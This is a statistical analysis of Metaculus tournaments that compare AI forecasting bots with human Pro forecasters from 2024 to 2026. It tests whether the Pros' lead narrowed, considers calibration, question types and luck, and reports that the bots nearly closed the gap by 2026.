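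The calibration and discrimination figures are unweighted, unlike the main result, so groups of related questions count for more in them. Metaculus also gives no margin of error for the 18-point difference in discrimination. That difference still probably shows more about how the two sides differed than the p-value does, and MaxRa suggested putting the discrimination charts in the summary for this reason.

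### The other bots against the Pros

Metaculus also compared the Pro median with the 32 bots that had answered more than half of the shared questions by weight. It reports that the Pros beat them all, 29 by a statistically significant margin. pgodzinai must be one of the three exceptions, since its gap wasn't significant.

This is far more than chance would produce. If all 32 bots had been as good as the Pros, we would expect fewer than one to lose significantly. However, the 32 results aren't independent, because every bot faced the same Pro forecasts on largely the same questions. If the Pros were lucky in Q4, that luck helped them against every bot.

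The comparison is also between single bots and the median forecast of ten Pros, so a bot could lose to the median and still beat several individual Pros. *How Does Forecast Quantity Impact Forecast Quality*, an analysis of Metaculus questions, found that accuracy improves only slowly beyond ten forecasters, so ten are enough to get most of the benefit of combining forecasts.

The Pros may have helped each other. Metaculus says that in Q2 2025 the Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. If the same was true in Q4 2024, a Pro who found a useful fact could have shared it with the other nine.

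pgodzinai had a smaller version of the same advantage, since it combined several runs of two language models. But those runs shared one prompt, and probably the same research, so a wrong figure like Nvidia's market value could affect all of them at once.

Metaculus didn't publish a ranking of individual Pros and bots for Q4, so it isn't clear how pgodzinai would have done against individual Pros. The next quarter's results suggest it would have struggled. In Q1 2025, Metaculus ranked individual Pros and bots together on the questions they shared, and the ten Pros took the first ten places. On the Yes/No questions alone, which are closer to the Q4 format, one bot made the top ten, in sixth place.

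## Whether the gap had narrowed since Q3 2024

Hickman and Liptay based the subtitle of their Q4 analysis, "Bots Are Closing The Gap", on a 2.4-point change in the bot team's average score against the Pros, from -11.3 in Q3 2024 to -8.9 in Q4. Metaculus calculated the Q3 score over questions with a total weight of 113, with a 95% interval of -21.8 to -0.7 and a p-value of 0.036. On average, the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the Pros did in Q3 and about 9% lower in Q4.

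Hickman and Liptay acknowledged that the improvement wasn't statistically significant. It was so small relative to the noise that it provided almost no evidence that the gap had narrowed.

### Testing the change

The Pros' lead was significant at the conventional 0.05 level in Q3 (p = 0.036) but not in Q4 (p = 0.079). That change doesn't show that the gap narrowed, because the two p-values are close and could easily have come from two tournaments with no change in anyone's skill. Determining whether it narrowed requires a test of the difference between the two scores.

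Metaculus published no details of such a test, but its two intervals are enough for a rough version. They imply standard errors of about 5.3 points for Q3 and 5.0 for Q4. The quarters used different questions, so the errors should be roughly independent, and the standard error of the change is

√(5.3² + 5.0²) ≈ 7.3 points.

The change of 2.4 points is a third of its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.74. The 95% interval for the change runs from a gap about 12 points wider to one about 17 points narrower. Someone with no prior opinion about the direction should put the chance that the gap had narrowed at about 63%.

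A different outcome on one question could have reversed the result. If Nvidia had finished 2024 as the world's most valuable company, pgodzinai's score on that question would have been 442 points lower. If the question counted at full weight, this would have lowered the Q4 average by 4.6, to about -13.5, and the gap would have appeared to widen since Q3.

The Q3 bots also seem to have benefited from luck. Their five best results came on questions where the Pros made confident forecasts, above 89% or below 11%, that turned out to be wrong. Metaculus checked whether the Pros had been systematically overconfident, decided they hadn't, and concluded that the bots had probably been lucky.

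The lack of a statistically significant improvement doesn't show that the bots had stood still, because the tournaments had too few questions to detect one reliably. To detect a true change of 2.4 points 80% of the time, Metaculus would have needed questions with a total weight of roughly 7,600 in each quarter, about 70 times the actual weight. Even if the bots had caught up completely, going from a true score of -11.3 to 0, two tournaments of this size would have produced a significant change only about a third of the time.

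### Different teams and different questions

The two scores also measured somewhat different things. The Q3 score belonged to the median of nine bots and the Q4 score to a single bot. (Metaculus said that leaving the tenth bot out of the Q3 team by mistake made no material difference.)

This comparison is fair if the aim is to track the best forecast the selection rule can produce from the competing bots, but it may understate how much individual bots improved. Taking the median of nine bots cancels out some of their errors, and in Q4 pgodzinai alone scored about as well against the Pros as the nine-bot median had in Q3.

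The questions were also new, and apparently harder. The selected bot team's baseline score on the bot-only questions fell from 62 in Q3 to 29 in Q4, equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 77% chance every time in Q3 and a 61% chance in Q4. The team's smaller size can't explain the drop, because a nine-bot team would have scored even lower, at 25.7.

Metaculus attributed the fall to its decision to ask more uncertain questions, and said it strongly believed that the bots had become more skilled. That's plausible, but baseline scores can't separate the bots' skill from the questions' difficulty.

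Head-to-head scores remove much of this problem, but not all of it. Good forecasters can gain little advantage on questions that are nearly certain or close to a coin flip. The Pros' advantage should be largest on questions where extra research improves the forecast, so a quarter with fewer of those questions would have a smaller gap even if neither the bots nor the Pros had changed.

### Other measures of progress

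Between Q3 and Q4 2024, discrimination rose from 21 to 26 percentage points for the bot team and from 36 to 44 for the Pros. The Pros' lead therefore grew from 15 points to 18, although the bots' figure stayed at just under 60% of the Pros'. These results don't suggest that the gap was closing, but there are no margins of error for any of the numbers, so the increase in the lead could easily be noise.

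The bots' calibration seems to have improved. The Q3 bot team tended to overestimate the probability of events. When it forecast 29%, the event happened only 12% of the time. Metaculus pointed out at the time that bot makers could fix this fairly easily by lowering their forecasts. In Q4, the bot pgodzinai was well calibrated, and its prompt gave the models a base rate of only about 35% for Metaculus questions resolving Yes.

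The worst errors also changed direction. In Q3, the bot team's five worst forecasts were all between 70% and 75%, and all five questions resolved No. In Q4, pgodzinai's five worst forecasts were all too low. Ten extreme cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the bias towards Yes having disappeared. If the bots did gain on the Pros between Q3 and Q4, it is more likely because this bias was corrected than because they had learned more about which events would happen.

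The Pros significantly beat 91% of individual bots in both quarters (31 of 34 in Q3 and 29 of 32 in Q4).

The best evidence that bots were improving is the falling rank of a simple template bot, running GPT-4o, that Metaculus hardly changed. It placed 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 and 17th of 44 in Q4, and Metaculus reports that it then dropped to 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the first two quarters of 2025. If this bot was equally good throughout, its competitors must have been getting better.

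The control was imperfect because, between Q3 and Q4, Metaculus switched its news source from Perplexity to AskNews and OpenAI made slight changes to GPT-4o. Metaculus believes the switch to AskNews helped its bots, which would make the fall from 4th to 17th stronger evidence that competing bots had improved.

Ranks are the bigger weakness. Bots that join late start with 0 points in the middle of the table, and bots that begin badly may drop out. The ranks of a template bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much less regular over the same four quarters, at 13th, 42nd, 34th and 54th. Metaculus calls this weak evidence of improvement on Yes/No questions, and even that improvement is relative to other bots. The field can get stronger because middling bots catch up with the leaders, while the leaders remain as far behind the Pros as before.

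One of the readers who had objected to the summary also asked whether the results supported the title's claim. Hickman conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic" and added that Q3 and Q4 had both produced null results. She was wrong about Q3, when the Pros' lead was statistically significant. The two null results were the Pros' lead in Q4 and the change in the gap since Q3.

### The gap widens in 2025

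The title of the following quarter's analysis was "Human Pros Crush Bots". These are the scores from all the comparisons up to December 2026:

| Tournament | Bot team | Score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | nine bots | -11.3 | -21.8 to -0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | pgodzinai | -8.9 | -18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | ten bots | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | ten bots | -20.03 | -28.63 to -11.41 |
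| Spring 2026 | ten bots | -1.25 | -4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | ten bots | -0.26 | about -6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is an estimate based on the published p-value.)

Metaculus changed the contest in Q1 2025. The bot team now always consisted of the ten bots with the highest total peer scores on the bot-only questions. More importantly, about half the questions that bots and Pros shared were now numeric or multiple-choice.

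Most of the drop in Q1 came from the new question types. Metaculus found that the bot team scored -9.8 on the 48 Yes/No questions, almost the same as in Q4, and -8.7 on the numeric ones. It scored -37.5 on the 24 multiple-choice questions, which made up a quarter of the questions but accounted for more than half of the total loss.

Multiple-choice questions explain less of the Q2 result. The bots again did worst on them, at -32.9, but also scored -14.8 on the 55 Yes/No questions, about 6 points lower than in Q4. That drop is roughly half of the overall decline. The Yes/No scores are very uncertain, though. If they varied from question to question as much as in Q4, each quarter's average has a margin of error of 13 or 14 points.

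Metaculus also suggests that the Pros had improved, because they had been practising as a team and had better AI tools for their research. The Pros it asked said that learning to work together and adopting each other's forecasting methods had helped more than the tools. If the Pros did improve, the bots could have become more accurate and still fallen further behind them.

Metaculus noted that the true score could have been -15 all along, and a rough calculation supports this. The average of the first four scores, weighted by precision, is -14.9, and a standard test for differences among them gives a p-value of about 0.3. If so, the bots did a little better than usual in Q4 2024 and a little worse in Q2 2025 by chance, and the apparent progress that gave the Q4 analysis its title was also due to chance.

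### The gap nearly closes in 2026

Metaculus's series has no Pro comparison for the second half of 2025. In the next comparison, in spring 2026, the bot team scored -1.25 over 99 questions. Wilson (2026) published the results in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

This time the change was far too large to explain by luck. The bot team had gained 18.8 points since Q2 2025, with a standard error of about 4.7 (p ≈ 0.0001). Its score on Yes/No questions also rose, from -14.8 to -2.5, so the gain didn't come only from bots learning to handle the newer question types.

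The improvement over 2024 is smaller and less certain. Neither 2024 score on its own differs significantly from the spring 2026 score. But the two 2024 scores average -10.1 and the two 2026 scores average -0.8, a difference of about 9 points, with a margin of error of 8. The bots had probably closed most of the gap by 2026, apparently after mid-2025.

The individual scores had also become much less spread out, with their standard deviation falling from about 49 points in Q4 2024 to about 18 in spring 2026. Either the bot team's forecasts had moved much closer to the Pros', or the tournament contained more questions on which both sides were nearly certain. Using ten bots also helps avoid wild forecasts like pgodzinai's on Nvidia.

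The Pros still did better than the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus notes that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. That can happen when one side is more confident, since it gains a little on most questions and occasionally loses a lot.

Testing a team of ten bots also favours the bots more than testing one alone, as was done with pgodzinai. The top-ranked bot's individual score against the Pros in spring 2026, -4.51, is therefore a closer comparison to pgodzinai's -8.9.

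Individual Pros remained ahead of individual bots, taking all of the top ten places in Q2 2025 and nine in spring 2026. The ranking slightly disadvantages bots that missed questions, because it adds up scores instead of averaging them. Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and placed 15th, but its average score would have put it fifth. That average is very uncertain because it is based on so few questions.

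The most recent results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), were published on 1 December 2026 and report a bot team score of -0.26, with no significant difference from the Pros (p = 0.935). Pros took the first four individual places and six of the top ten. Choosing good bots still mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored -12.08. Wilson describes the gain of about 1 point since spring (p = 0.784) as no clear change. The evidence that the gap had narrowed in Q4 2024 was about as weak.

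AI also came close to the best humans in other contests in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July, but Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the top systems may partly be repackaging prediction-market prices, a practice Metaculus's tournaments try to prevent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasters held first place and five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup (formerly the Quarterly Cup) on 20 August. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, likens these to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.
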